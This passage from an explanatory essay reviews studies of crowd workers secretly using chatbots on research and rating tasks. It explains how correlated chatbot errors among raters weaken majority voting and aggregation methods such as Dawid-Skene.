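All of these methods assume that the raters are people making their own judgments. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) used keystroke records and an AI-text detector to estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Its detector flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the others, or about a third overall.

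Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures are not a good guide to other tasks. The latest figure is much lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (October 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study, they had used it for only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise in over three years. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

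The true figure could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. The figure for Prolific as a whole could be lower, since everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly. Raters who work directly for AI companies may behave differently.

An AI-use rate of 1% would hardly change most votes, but the rate may be higher among raters of long AI answers. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen. Workers also faced little risk of rejection. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

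Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had seen AI-written ones. Fourteen of the 44 had noticed because different workers' answers were suspiciously similar, a clue that a rating of "correct" doesn't provide.

AI help could make individual raters more accurate, but it also makes their errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies on pairs of answers, and each chose the better one 91% to 93% of the time, probably more often than most lay raters could. But all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Raters who consult different chatbots would therefore still share many mistakes.

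If 11 raters each missed 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, as the programmers did, and voted independently, their majority vote would miss about 23% of those answers. If four of the 11 instead copied the verdict of a chatbot that had missed the error, only two of the other seven would have to miss it for the majority to be wrong, which would happen about 83% of the time.

The aggregation rules would also work less well. The Dawid-Skene method would tend to rate the four copiers as reliable because they agree with one another. The surprisingly popular rule would have fewer informed dissenters to draw on if people who might have checked a source asked a chatbot instead. Planted errors would still reveal the problem if the chatbot also missed them.
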